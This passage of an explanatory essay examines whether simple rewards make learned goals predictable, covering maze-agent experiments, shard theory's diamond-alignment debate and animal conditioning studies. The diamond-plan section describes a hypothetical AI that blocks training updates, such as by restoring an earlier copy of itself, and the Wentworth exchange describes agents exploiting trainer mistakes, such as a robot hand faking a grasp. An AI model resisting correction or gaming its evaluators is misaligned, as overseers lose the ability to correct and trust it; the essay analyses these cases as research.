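Suppose cross has a salience of 2, red and black each have a salience of 1, and there is no carry-over between features. Suppose also that $1/\tau$ is 4 and all weights start at 0. (Brown and Young's fitted $1/\tau$ was about 1.4, but a larger number makes the differences easier to see.) For a red cross, $S^T\phi$ has a 2 for cross and a 1 for red, so its squared length is $4 + 1 = 5$. The missing value is 4, so the weights become $\tfrac{4}{5}\times 2 = 1.6$ for cross and $\tfrac{4}{5}\times 1 = 0.8$ for red. Multiplying by salience again gives a value of 3.2 for cross and 0.8 for red.

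Cross is twice as salient as red but ends up with four times the value, because salience makes a feature's weight grow faster and also increases the value that each unit of weight adds. When this agent has to choose between a black cross (value 3.2) and a red ring (value 0.8), it chooses the cross in about 92% of the episodes in which it reaches either one.

Now suppose the agent trains on a black cross. Its value for cross already makes this object worth 3.2, so only 0.8 is missing. The formula adds 0.64 to cross and 0.16 to black. An agent trained only on the black cross would have given black a value of 0.8. The table shows the values after these and other training histories.

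| Training | Cross | Red | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 3.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Black cross only | 3.20 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 3.84 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 3.84 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Both in the same stage | 3.56 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The agent trained on the red cross and then the black cross values the red cross at 4.64 and the black cross at 4. When both are in the maze, it goes for the red one about 65% of the time, although its most recent training rewarded only the black one.

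Brown and Young's fitted constants can account for the difference between the red cross and the red diamond in the same way. If the weights start at zero, red gets about a third of the total value after training on a red cross and about 56% after training on a red diamond, because diamond is much less salient than cross.

Adding a distractor can change what the agent learns without changing the reward rule. Suppose the goal is a red cross and the maze also contains a black cross that earns nothing. Each update makes the goal's features more attractive and the distractor's less attractive. Both objects are crosses, so the two effects on the weight for cross mostly cancel out. If the agent currently reaches the goal 70% of the time, the distractor 25% and neither 5%, the updates to the weights for cross, red and black are proportional to 0.10, 0.30 and −0.25. The weight for red now grows three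 times as fast as the weight for cross, even though cross is twice as salient.

### How good the forecasts were

Brown and Young's figure of 89.73% measures how consistent the agents' preferences were, not how accurately training histories predicted them. Where an agent clearly preferred one of two objects, forecasts from training histories identified that object 87.71% of the time. This fell to 79.03% when the researchers ignored how often agents reached neither object and compared only how often they reached one object relative to the other. Both accuracy figures are for the same agents that the researchers used to fit the constants.

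They did use separate agents to check the size of the errors. The table gives the errors of their method and of the altered versions, where lower is better. The middle column is for training histories they left out when fitting the constants, and the last column is for two-stage agents forecast from one-stage agents.

| Version of the method | Error on held-out histories | Error on two-stage agents |
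|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the goals | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Adds values for pairs of features, but no carry-over | 0.164 | 0.201 |
| No carry-over between features | 0.179 | 0.207 |
| Knows only the latest goal | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal chances for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

When Brown and Young fitted a separate value for every object to each agent's own choices, the error was still 0.092, so even a perfect choice of values wouldn't bring it to zero. On the full set of agents, the forecasts closed about 79% of the gap between equal chances and this limit. They used 57 constants, while the separate values required 7,152.

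On held-out histories, the full method beat the version that ignored order by 0.002, which is less than the standard error of either figure, about 0.003. The worked example suggests why. Training on both crosses in the same stage gives nearly the same value for cross as training on them in sequence, and the versions differ mainly over the small values for red and black. Brown and Young also found no strong effect of order unless the two goals shared a feature. Of the 96 two-stage agents without distractors, only 40 had goals that shared exactly one feature, and another eight trained on the same object twice. The researchers say their model may not fully capture how order matters. The full method had a clearer advantage when forecasting two-stage agents from one-stage agents.

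The version that was given only the latest goal made a more serious mistake. In the example, it would give red no value for the agent that trained on the red cross and then the black cross, and so predict that the agent prefers black.

Brown and Young trained only one agent per training history, with one random seed, which is a weakness of the experiment. They argue that their many similar histories partly make up for this, since a feature that matters for one agent should matter for others too. This is reasonable for general patterns, such as the strong effect of crosses. But the results of Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that a second agent with the same history might have made different choices. Some of the remaining forecast error may therefore be due to chance, which a better description of the training wouldn't remove. Retraining a few dozen of the agents with new seeds would show how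 much of the error is due to chance.

The simplicity of the reward can't explain why some of these forecasts were better than others, because the reward was about equally simple for every agent. Knowing which object earned the reward probably helped a great deal. The version given only the latest goal and the constants achieved about three quarters of the full method's improvement over equal chances. However, Brown and Young didn't test a version with the constants but without the goals, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from knowing the reward.

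A forecaster who knows the reward but not the constants can be badly wrong. In the worked example, a forecaster might know which object earned the reward but assume that red was twice as salient as cross. They would then predict that the agent trained on a red cross chooses a red ring over a black cross 92% of the time, when it would actually do so only 8% of the time.

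## Shard theory's case for simple rewards, and the replies

The first things Brown and Young's maze agents learned affected what they learned next. Effects like this are central to the general account of learned goals in shard theory, a research program that Alex Turner and Quintin Pope started in 2022. The program has also produced the most detailed argument that a simple reward could give an agent the goal its designer chose.

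A shard is a learned influence on decisions that past rewards strengthened and that is active only in some situations. For example, a robot might have one shard that makes it more likely to walk toward a diamond it can see and another that makes it more likely to turn around at walls.

### The separate claims

*Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* (2023) recommends evaluating the theory's claims one at a time, because a reader can accept some and reject others. The least disputed claim is that reward strengthens the computations that preceded it, which is more or less what the policy-gradient update does. But this claim doesn't specify which computations those will be. That depends on the network's initial weights, how the agent explores, how the algorithm assigns credit, the environment, and the curriculum (the sequence of tasks the agent trains on).

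Shard theorists also claim that the resulting influences depend on context. A computation that led to reward in one situation becomes active again in similar ones, and several can be active at once. On one interpretation, each adds to the scores of the actions it favors, and softmax turns the totals into probabilities. Suppose a diamond shard adds 2 to the score for going left when a diamond is two steps to the left, but only 0.5 when it is eight steps to the left. Another shard always adds 1 to the score for going right, toward a corner. The agent then goes for the near diamond 73% of the time and for the far one 38% of the time. To predict this, a forecaster needs to know how strong each shard is and how its strength changes with distance, which the reward function doesn't specify.

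Shard theorists also claim that early shards influence what an agent experiences later. An agent that already walks toward diamonds spends more time near them, so more of its rewards arrive while the diamond shard is active, and the shard grows. The agent seldom tries things that none of its shards favor, so rewards for those things have little effect. The outcome is therefore path dependent, meaning it depends on the order of events.

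Path dependence alone would make forecasting harder, because an early accident in training could have lasting effects. But shard theorists think the process is regular enough for designers to steer it by choosing a reward schedule, which sets the situations the agent meets, their order, and the reward it gets in each. Of the theory's claims, this comes closest to the strong reading of the simplicity claim, but two schedules can use the same reward function and still produce different agents.

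*Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* mentions simplicity only in a list of further claims at the end, where it says that mathematically simple reward functions can sometimes reinforce complex, desired behavior. This could be true even if no one could predict which simple rewards will work.

According to the same essay, it is hard to derive testable predictions about policy-gradient agents from the definition of a shard. Training also strengthens useless actions that an agent happens to take just before a reward, but these aren't part of a shard, because a shard by definition helped to obtain reward. The essay also reports that Turner himself thinks calling shard theory a "theory" may have been a mistake. His diamond proposal is easier to evaluate because it describes a particular training process.

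### From a reward near diamonds to an AI that makes them

In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Turner describes how a designer might train an AI to make lots of diamonds. He chose diamonds because they are much simpler than human values. He asks only whether the designer can choose a goal and have it last, so the AI doesn't have to be safe, and in the story it kills everyone. It also doesn't have to make as many diamonds as possible, because Turner considers an agent devoted to a single quantity "extremely hard and anti-natural".

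Training starts without any reward. A large network learns to predict images, text and other data that include a lot about diamonds. It then learns to imitate people moving around in a simulation, some of whom walk toward diamonds because they want them, and the designer transfers the network to a real robot. Turner expects this reward-free training to give the network roughly the human concept of a diamond. He relies on the natural abstractions hypothesis, the idea that different learners studying the same world arrive at similar concepts.

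Next, the robot gets a reward for approaching a diamond that it can see. The network can already recognize diamonds and walk to things, so a small change to its weights can connect the two abilities, and Turner expects the updates to favor such changes. A simple reward helps most with predicting the outcome at this step. But the reward has to be simple in terms of concepts the network already has, so the same reward wouldn't support this prediction for a network with random weights.

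The updates could just as easily teach the robot to approach gems or shiny objects. To prevent this, the trainers replace the diamond with a sapphire, five chairs, a shiny white object or some other small object, and penalize the robot for approaching these. They can also inspect the network and adjust the scenes until only its diamond feature separates the rewarded approaches from the penalized ones. The reward rule stays short, but the forecast now depends on how well the trainers choose the scenes, much as it did when experimenters moved the coin in CoinRun. It also depends on timing, and Turner wants this training done before the agent knows that it is in training, so that it can't behave well merely to keep its existing values.

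The robot then moves on to harder tasks, such as simulated chess and real mazes, and always finishes near a diamond with a reward. Each task strengthens the skills it uses, but every reward strengthens the diamond shard. Rewarding one feature throughout does make the learned goal easier to predict here, as long as nothing else is equally constant, as the trainers' presence might be. Turner's argument also requires the diamond shard to form first. Once it reliably earns the reward, he argues, there is little left to teach the network a rival concept, an effect similar to the blocking that Brown and Young observed.

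Turner complicates the reward at one point by having the trainers offer a choice between two diamonds for certain and a 50% chance of five. They reward the gamble, which is worth 2.5 diamonds on average, and penalize the safe choice. This is supposed to make the agent care about the expected number of diamonds, but the rule is no longer "reward the robot near diamonds", since the agent can now receive two diamonds and a penalty. Turner acknowledges that training on these choices may also make the agent care somewhat about reward itself.

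Eventually the AI understands its own training. It foresees that some updates would lead to fewer diamonds by making it care less about them, so it prevents those updates. For example, it might restore an earlier copy of itself whenever its values shift. From then on, the forecast relies on the AI's foresight and existing goals, and the reward function hardly matters.

In the last step, the AI settles conflicts among its shards and adopts one stable set of goals. By then it has shards for acquiring, making, seeing and being near diamonds, and others for power, games, reward and human approval. Turner expects the shard for acquiring diamonds to dominate, partly because of the lotteries. He leaves open whether that shard would survive a large change in how the AI understands itself. For example, an AI that believed it was a robot might discover that it is a program spread across a server farm,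 and it is unclear what "near a diamond" would then mean to it.

### Mistaken rewards

John Wentworth thought most of the steps were right, but objected that the trainers would make mistakes. An influence tied to their judgments would then match the rewards better than one tied to diamonds, so training would favor it. Pope replied that networks are bad at working out the distant causes of what they observe, and tend to memorize exceptions instead.

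Wentworth answered that the agent doesn't need to understand the whole judging process, because it can exploit any simple pattern in the errors. His example was a simulated robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to hover in front of a ball so that it appeared to be grasping it.

Turner asked what would go wrong if the trainers rewarded 99% of approaches to cut gems but only 90% of approaches to uncut ones. He expected the agent only to like cut gems somewhat more. Wentworth agreed that missed rewards are not very dangerous, and said the danger comes from rewarding the wrong thing, such as a convincing fake. "Looks like a diamond" is probably as natural a concept as "diamond". If the trainers reward fakes as well as real diamonds, the influence tied to appearance gains an advantage over the one tied to diamonds, and it could prevail when they later conflict.

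They also disagreed about how quickly such errors add up. Turner expected a fairly smooth relationship, in which a few more mistakes produce a slightly weaker diamond shard. Wentworth suggested that the better-matching influence could gain weight exponentially. Suppose the trainers wrongly reward 10 convincing fakes in 1,000 trials. The diamond shard ends up about 1% weaker than its rival if each mistake deprives it of only one trial's worth of strengthening, but about 1,000 times weaker if each mistake halves its relative weight. Wentworth later said his objection didn't depend on exponential growth, since long training on varied data might eliminate imperfect matches anyway. Neither had an experiment that could settle the question.

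A simple calculation suggests that the number of errors matters less than whether the agent can recognize the cases where they occur. Suppose approaching a fake earns −1 if the trainers notice it and 1 if they don't. If they notice 90% of fakes, approaching one earns −0.8 on average. An agent that can tell fakes from diamonds, but can't tell which fakes the trainers will miss, will learn to avoid all fakes. An agent that can recognize the ones they will miss will learn to approach those, because they earn 1 every time. The judging errors that spread in Yue and Vance's experiments were also of a recognizable kind. So Wentworth is right to worry about errors with a pattern, and a short reward rule doesn't prevent them, because a person or a detector still has to decide what counts as a diamond.

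### Approaching diamonds and making them

Wentworth also argued that the goals Turner wants are more complex than they look. The network may already have a concept of diamonds, but "approach a diamond" and "produce a diamond" combine that concept with others. He compared these goals to sentences in the network's internal language, and warned that a sentence describing the trainers' mistakes could be just as short.

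Turner said he had already assumed that goals combine several concepts. In his plan the robot learns how to approach things by imitating people, so the reward only has to connect that skill to diamonds. This is a reasonable answer for approaching diamonds, but it doesn't cover making them, which the plan doesn't directly reward. Wentworth thought the agent might only want to be near many diamonds, and might even dislike diamonds existing far away. He proposed rewarding the total amount of diamond in the environment instead. Turner replied that the trainers could add diamond-making to the tasks, although he expected an agent that likes acquiring diamonds to start making them anyway.

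So even two people who knew the reward and the training plan in detail disagreed about whether the agent would make diamonds or just stay near them. The reward is short, but being near a diamond, owning it and having made it often occur together.

In the same exchange, Wentworth made probably the best argument for the strong reading. He argued that if the rewarded thing has a short description in concepts a pretrained network already has, influences tied to it should appear quickly, and training should then strengthen the ones that best match the rewards. This gives the simplicity claim a mechanism, but the simplicity is measured inside the network, as in his argument about compact policies. The argument also implies that the agent will pursue whatever the rewards actually tracked, including the trainers' mistakes.

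Turner accepted part of this. He thinks designers should ask whether they are directly rewarding the behavior they want the agent's values to produce, instead of asking what an agent would do if it maximized its reward function.

### Many goals instead of one

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubted that the AI would end up with a diamond goal. He expected a collection of related goals instead, such as glittering things, stones cut in particular styles, and closeness to diamonds. He also argued that a robot trained only to walk to diamonds would never become intelligent, while training tasks that require thought would reward other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently.

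Turner replied that his curriculum does include demanding tasks, each with a diamond at the end. He agreed that other goals would form, but saw no reason for them to replace the diamond goal when they could exist alongside it. He conceded that the diamond shard might not form properly, and called this one of the main ways his plan could fail.

Soares also worried about what the AI would do when it reflected on its conflicting goals. The result depends heavily on how the AI resolves the conflicts, and it may not favor the most prominent goal. For example, a person may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group but feel slightly uneasy about it, and decide on reflection that the unease was justified. Soares thought whatever best satisfied the AI's mixture of goals would probably not be diamonds.

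Turner answered that a strong diamond shard would weigh against any settlement that produced no diamonds. He even thinks having many shards is good, because it makes it more likely that at least one is what the designer wanted. Wentworth was less optimistic, arguing that if all the shards are imperfect in similar ways, a single plan could satisfy them all and still produce nothing the designer wanted.

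Soares and Turner were partly discussing different problems. Soares wanted a method for building an AI that reliably pursues one specified thing, while Turner was content with an AI that makes many diamonds and does other things too. Turner's lower standard makes his plan more plausible but the forecast less informative. Even if everything goes as he describes, an AI trained with a reward for diamonds would also want power and like games. He predicted those goals from the tasks it practiced, so someone who knew only the reward function would miss them.

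The concern about reflection has persisted. In *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* (2026), an online discussion, one participant argues that shard theory describes current language models fairly well, but expects more intelligent systems to become more coherent and either maximize whichever goals become dominant or start pursuing reward itself. If this prediction is right, a forecast based on an agent's early shards could fail just when the agent becomes most capable.

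### A network rewarded only for reaching cheese

The main experimental evidence for shard theory comes from the maze in which an agent was rewarded for reaching cheese. The team behind the maze and CoinRun experiments had trained 15 networks with the same reward, 10 points for reaching the cheese, but varied where the cheese appeared during training. It was always in the top-right square for the first network, somewhere in the top-right 2 × 2 squares for the second, and so on up to 15 × 15. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), which Turner supervised, mostly examined the 5 × 5 network.

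Before releasing the results, the team asked outsiders to predict them in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, which Turner posted as TurnTrout. The post described the reward, the training mazes and the network. Two respondents expected the agent to generally head for the top-right corner but turn aside for cheese that was close enough. They reasoned from where the cheese had been in training and how this kind of network processes images. One of them had already talked to the team about the results, so their predictions are only weak evidence that outsiders could forecast the behavior.

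Mini and colleagues ran the network in new mazes and kept 5,239 runs in which the cheese lay outside its usual region and the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some point. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of these runs, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model that used only three distances was right 82.4% of the time, making about 38% fewer errors than always guessing "cheese".

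The network was more likely to go for cheese that was close to the top-right corner, a few steps from where the routes split, or close to that point in a straight line. The effect of straight-line distance is odd because the mazes have walls, so only the number of steps should matter to an agent looking for the quickest route. Mini and colleagues take it as a sign that seeing cheese nearby activates the network's pursuit of it. They are less sure of this effect than of the effect of steps, and removing either the number of steps or the straight-line distance from the model lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point. Removing the distance from the cheese to the corner lowered it to 75.9%.

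As with Brown and Young's preference scores, this accuracy came from watching the same network, so it doesn't show that anyone could have derived the pattern from the reward.

### Editing the network

The researchers then looked for the cause of this behavior inside the network. About halfway through, the network represents the maze in 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers called activations. In 11 of these channels, high activations marked the position of the cheese. To check whether the network used these channels, the researchers replaced their activations with those from another maze. This changed the network's preferred action at the split in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was elsewhere in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

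They could also redirect the network by setting just one of the 32,768 activations to a high value. The network then often headed for the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the usual route to the corner. In 13 × 13 mazes, the probability of each correct step toward the target averaged about 0.65, or 0.70 when the researchers edited all 11 channels. At 0.65 per step, the network would complete a ten-step route without a pause or wrong turn only about 1% of the time, although it could still arrive less directly. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any edit, so the network must also have tracked the cheese in ways the researchers hadn't found.

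Another edit subtracted the difference between the network's activations with and without the cheese, which made the network much less likely to go for the cheese. A similar edit, made by comparing mazes whose top-right ends were at different heights, made it more likely to go to the corner. Applying both edits at once produced both effects, which suggests that the two tendencies are at least partly separate. But subtracting the cheese difference usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese, so it may have changed what the network perceived rather than what it was pursuing. Adding the difference didn't make the network seek cheese more.

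A single goal might still explain some of this behavior. The team considered an agent that values being near the corner, places a fixed value on cheese, and cares less about later rewards. Such an agent would also favor nearby cheese but would have no reason to respond to straight-line distance separately from the number of steps. One critic suspected that the mixture of goals came from a weak training method, and was willing to bet at even odds that an agent trained with Dreamer would find the cheese more than 90% of the time. If the critic is right, the same reward would lead to different goals under different training methods.

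The other networks provide more direct evidence about the reward. The two trained with cheese in the smallest regions never pursued it outside the top-right 5 × 5 squares. The remaining 13 did, though all of them were less likely to go for cheese that was more steps away or farther from the corner. All 15 had the same simple reward, so this difference must have come from something else, most likely the training mazes, and couldn't have been predicted from the reward alone.

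### The reward or the order of experience

The maze study supports the claim that one reward can produce several tendencies that depend on context. It doesn't test Turner's diamond plan, in which the network learns concepts before it receives any reward and the order of the tasks protects its early goals. Each maze network instead started with random weights and trained on one kind of maze throughout.

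In the comments on *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, one reader doubted that Turner's main tool, path dependence, would work in large networks. The reader argued that each update changes a larger network less, so training may strengthen every influence that would have helped, instead of building mainly on those that came first. The reader added that developers also train larger networks on more data, which might offset this effect, and judged the plan "too good to be true". Turner replied that seeming too good to be true was no reason for the plan to fail. Brown and Young found that early values persisted, but only in small networks.

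The strong reading has a problem whichever of them is right. If the order of training matters a lot, agents with the same reward function can end up with different goals, so a forecaster needs to know their training histories. If it matters little, Wentworth's argument for simple rewards becomes more convincing. But then an early diamond shard has little protection against a rival that fits later rewards better, and Turner's plan loses the mechanism that was supposed to preserve the shard.

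Shard theory therefore gives more reason to base the forecast on things other than the reward function than to accept the strong reading. In Turner's plan, the prediction depends mostly on the concepts the network starts with, the scenes that separate diamonds from other objects, and the order of the tasks. A simple reward still has practical advantages, because trainers can apply it more consistently and keep it the same across many tasks, and Turner's plan needs them to do both.

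An experiment could compare how much the reward function and the order of training scenes each affect what an agent learns. Researchers could train copies of one pretrained network, some with a simple reward and others with a more complicated one. Within each group, some copies would see the scenes in one order and the rest would see the same scenes in another. If changing the order altered the agents' choices in new situations more than changing the reward did, a forecaster would learn more from the order of training scenes than from the reward function.

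## What animals and people learn from simple rewards

Psychologists have trained animals with food for more than a century, often using rules as simple as "a pellet drops each time the rat presses the lever." The experimenter chooses the rule and can later change the situation to see what the animal does. If simple rewards make learned goals predictable, these experiments should provide evidence of it.

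Experimenters train animals in two main ways. In instrumental conditioning, food depends on what the animal does, as reward does in reinforcement learning. In Pavlovian conditioning, food follows a signal such as a light or a tone, whatever the animal does. In both, the experimenter controls only the food. The reward signals that change the animal's brain arise inside the brain and may also respond to other things.

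### How one signal blocks another

In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule for how much an animal learns about a signal on each trial:

$$\Delta V = \alpha\beta\,(\lambda - \Sigma V)$$

$V$ is how strongly the animal expects food after the signal, and $\Delta V$ is the change in $V$ in one trial. The constant $\alpha$ depends on how salient the signal is, and $\beta$ depends on the outcome. $\lambda$ is the highest strength the outcome can support, and $\Sigma V$ is the sum of the strengths of all the signals present. An animal therefore learns a lot when a meal surprises it and nothing when it fully expected the meal.

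Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and $\alpha\beta$ is 0.2 for both a tone and a light, and food follows the tone for 20 trials. The tone's strength rises by 0.2 on the first trial, by 0.2 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.16 on the second, and reaches about 0.988 by the end. Then the light begins to come on with the tone. Because the animal already expects the food, the light gains only 0.2 × (1 − 0.988) ≈ 0.002 on its first trial, and it never gets above 0.006. If the tone and the light appear together from the start, each reaches 0.5.

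Psychologists call this blocking, which Leon Kamin had demonstrated in rats a few years earlier using a noise, a light and an electric shock. The light isn't hard to notice. If the experimenter doubles $\lambda$ by giving more food when the light first appears, the rule predicts that the light will reach about 0.5 after all.

Once the light has appeared, both animals in the example get the same signals and the same food, so the reward at that stage can't explain why only one responds to the light. Someone who knows the rule and the earlier training can predict the difference. Much the same happened with the maze agents that learned little about crosses because they already valued red.

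But $V$ measures only how strongly an animal expects food. It doesn't specify how the animal will act on that expectation, and much of what surprised later experimenters was the animals' behavior.

### Tastes, lights and illness

The Rescorla–Wagner rule gives each signal one $\alpha$ and each outcome one $\beta$, so if rats learn quickly about a signal with one outcome, they should also learn quickly about it with another. John Garcia and Robert Koelling had already found a counterexample in 1966. Their rats drank sweet water from a spout that set off a light and a noise when they licked it. Some rats then got electric shocks, and others became ill. As Garcia (1981) recounts, the shocked rats later avoided bright, noisy water but not sweet water. The rats that had been ill did the reverse.

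No choice of constants fits both results. When the outcome is illness, learning must be faster for taste than for light and noise, so $\alpha_{\text{taste}}\,\beta_{\text{illness}} > \alpha_{\text{light}}\,\beta_{\text{illness}}$, which requires $\alpha_{\text{taste}} > \alpha_{\text{light}}$. When the outcome is shock, learning must be faster for light and noise, which requires $\alpha_{\text{light}} > \alpha_{\text{taste}}$. The rule can fit both results only if each pair of signal and outcome has its own constant. With ten signals and ten outcomes, that takes 100 constants instead of 20.

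According to the historical account *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, the original experiment lacked important controls, but later research included them. Garcia's group also found the same pattern with different signals. Hungry rats that received shocks avoided food pellets based on their size but not their taste, while rats that became ill avoided them based on taste but not size.

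A forecaster who knew only the punishment could predict that the rats would avoid something that had come with it. To predict what they would avoid, the forecaster also had to know that rats connect illness with what they taste. This connection makes sense for an animal that can poison itself, but a description of the training wouldn't reveal it.

### Animals that gave up food

The rats at least learned to avoid things that had come before a punishment, but some animals start to behave in ways that lose them the reward. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes cases from the Brelands' business, which trained animals for exhibits and television. They had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, mostly with success.

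In one task, pigs had to pick up large wooden coins and put them in a "piggy bank", and they got food after every four or five coins. They learned quickly and at first carried the coins eagerly. Over weeks or months, pig after pig slowed down, because it kept dropping the coins, pushing them along the ground with its snout and tossing them in the air. Eventually a pig needed about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and it no longer earned enough food in a day. Making the pigs hungrier didn't help.

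A raccoon learned to pick up a single coin and, with some reluctance, drop it in a metal box. When it had to deposit two coins, it rubbed them together for minutes at a time and dipped them in and out of the box. The rubbing got worse, although rubbing never earned the raccoon any food.

Breland and Breland call this instinctive drift and summarize it as "learned behavior drifts toward instinctive behavior." Pigs root in the ground for food, and raccoons rub and wash their food, which can remove a crayfish's shell. The Brelands conclude that trainers had wrongly assumed that animals start as blank slates, that differences between species hardly matter, and that an animal can learn to connect any response with any signal about equally well.

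Their chickens came close to being tested in a new situation. A chicken in a long cage pulled a loop to swing a toy bat at a ball. If the ball reached the back fence, the chicken ran to the other end of the cage for food. When the trainers removed the cage to take photographs, well-trained chickens chased the ball all over the field and pecked at it. They had never been able to reach the ball before, and chasing it had never earned them food.

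The Brelands picked these examples from their failures and gave few counts, so the cases don't show how common drift is. A forecaster who knew only the reward would have been right about most of their animals, and about the pigs for the first few weeks. Someone who also knew how pigs find food might have guessed what the drift would look like, though the Brelands didn't foresee it.

Drift also differs from the CoinRun result. The CoinRun agent earned full reward in training by running to the wall, so the reward did not favor any other behavior. The pig kept rooting even though this delayed its meals.

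### Pigeons that peck when pecking cancels food

Researchers have studied a similar effect in pigeons under better-controlled laboratory conditions. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* describes a procedure in which Brown and Jenkins lit a small disk, called a key, shortly before delivering grain. The pigeons didn't have to do anything to get the grain, but 68 of 70 pecked the key within 160 trials, most for the first time between trials 20 and 40.

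Williams and Williams (1969), in *Auto-Maintenance in the Pigeon*, then turned off the key light and withheld food whenever a pigeon pecked the lit key. The best policy was to wait. According to Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014), in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, most of the pigeons kept pecking, though less than before, and lost a good deal of food. Only one collected more than 90% of what was available.

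The Rescorla–Wagner rule can help explain why such pecking might continue without becoming constant. Suppose for simplicity that $\lambda$ is 1 and that a pigeon pecks with a probability equal to the light's strength, $V$. Food then follows the light with probability $1 - V$, and $V$ moves toward that number. It settles where $V = 1 - V$, at 0.5, so the pigeon pecks half the time and loses half its food. Whenever the pigeon doesn't peck, food follows the light and makes the light attractive again.

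The pigeons did respond to the consequences of pecking, however. Williams and Williams added a second key that lit up at the same time but had no effect when pecked. The pigeons mostly pecked that one. When the experimenters swapped the two keys' roles, the pigeons soon switched. They seem to have learned from the consequences where to peck, but not to stop pecking.

In a later experiment by Sanabria and colleagues, however, the pigeons largely stopped pecking, and the few pecks that remained were about what one would expect after a light stops predicting food. Lesaint and colleagues explain the conflicting results with a model that adds together two influences on behavior, what the pigeon has learned about which actions lead to food and the value it attaches to individual objects such as the key. Simulated pigeons that rely mainly on object values lose almost half their food, while those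 that rely mainly on the consequences of their actions soon stop pecking.

This is a plausible account, but the researchers set the model's constants by hand to match results they already knew. The experiments also differed in that a peck turned off the light at once in the original, while the light stayed on for a fixed time in the later one. If pigeons find it rewarding to turn off a light, that alone could explain some of the original pecking.

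The rule for giving food can be stated in one sentence in both experiments. Predicting that the pigeons would collect as much food as possible would have been about right for Sanabria's birds but wrong for nearly all the birds in the earlier experiment.

### Two responses to the same lever

Rats provide clearer evidence that individuals can learn different things from the same reward. In *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning* (2011), Flagel, Clark and colleagues presented rats with a lever for eight seconds and then delivered food in a tray, regardless of what the rats did. Some rats learned to approach and handle the lever (sign-tracking), while others learned to go to the tray and wait (goal-tracking).

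The rats came from a breeding program that had selected for high or low activity in a new environment for 20 generations. The high-activity line consistently became sign-trackers and the low-activity line goal-trackers. Both lines learned their response at about the same rate, so the lever worked equally well as a predictor of food in both. But the sign-trackers also came to want the lever itself. When the rats could poke their noses into a hole to make the lever appear, without getting food, both lines did so more than rats for which lever and food had been unrelated, and the effect was larger in the sign-trackers.

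Some rats nibble the lever and others wait at the tray, but both kinds get all the food. The reward therefore doesn't predict which response a rat will learn. Neither does the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which would give the lever the same associative strength in both kinds of rat. The rats' breeding line predicted the response very well.

Flagel and colleagues also measured dopamine, a chemical that many neuroscientists think carries the brain's prediction error. In sign-trackers, the response to the lever grew during training while the response to food shrank, as a prediction error should. In goal-trackers, the response to food stayed the same, even though the rats had learned to expect it. A drug that blocks dopamine receptors prevented the active line from learning to sign-track but didn't prevent the other line from learning to goal-track. But a 2019 study, *Differential involvement of dopamine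 receptor subtypes*, found that one type of dopamine receptor matters for learning both responses. A 2026 review, *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, still describes the difference between the two kinds of rat as a challenge to the view that dopamine only signals prediction errors.

Ordinary rats vary too. Researchers often sort them with an index that Datta, Datta and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond dopamine*, describe. It is the average of three scores, each between −1 and 1:

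$$\text{index} = \frac{P + R + L}{3}$$

$P$ is the probability of touching the lever minus the probability of entering the food cup. $R$ is the number of lever contacts minus the number of cup entries, divided by their total. $L$ is how much sooner the rat reaches the lever than the cup, as a fraction of the time the lever is present. A rat might touch the lever on 90% of trials and enter the cup on 30%, make 40 contacts and 10 entries, and reach the lever after two seconds and the cup after six. Its scores would be 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, which average to an index of about 0.57. A rat with an index above 0.5 counts as a sign-tracker, one below −0.5 as a goal-tracker, and one in between as an intermediate. These cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, since the rats lie on a continuum (*When cues take the wheel*, 2026).

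Another 2026 study, *Probing the habitual and compulsive-like basis of (dys)functional checking*, classified 119 rats after the same kind of training and found 51 goal-trackers, 35 intermediates and 33 sign-trackers. Someone who knew these totals and guessed "goal-tracker" every time would be right for 43% of the rats. Goal-tracking was the most common response among the 95 males and sign-tracking among the 24 females, so guessing the most common response for each rat's sex would be right for 49%. Knowing the food rule wouldn't improve either guess, because the rule was the same for every rat.

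A rat's tendency to sign-track or goal-track is heritable and fairly stable over its life, according to Datta and colleagues, but researchers can shift it without changing the food. In one experiment that Datta and colleagues describe, the drug scopolamine made rats sign-track less and goal-track more. In another, male rats that had consumed THC, the main active ingredient of cannabis, in adolescence sign-tracked more as adults, while females did not. *Chemogenetic Inhibition of Lateral Hypothalamus Inputs to the Paraventricular Thalamus Reduces Goal-Tracking* (2026) reports that suppressing one brain pathway reduced visits to the food cup but had no effect on sign-tracking. The two responses therefore seem to depend on partly separate brain mechanisms, even though rats learn both from the same food reward.

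Researchers look for similar differences in people. *Human sign-tracking and its relationship with attentional biases for alcohol* (2026) gives the sound of a coffee machine as an example of a cue. But people rarely walk up to a cue and handle it, so researchers usually have to infer how strongly it attracts them from where they look, which makes the human evidence less direct.

### When the food changes value

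A rat that presses a lever for food may be trying to get the food, or it may be pressing out of habit. To tell which, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats in the early 1980s to press a lever for food pellets and then, away from the lever, made the rats ill after they ate the same kind of pellet. Back at the lever, which no longer delivered anything, these rats pressed less than rats that had not learned to dislike the pellets, so they had apparently been pressing to get the food.

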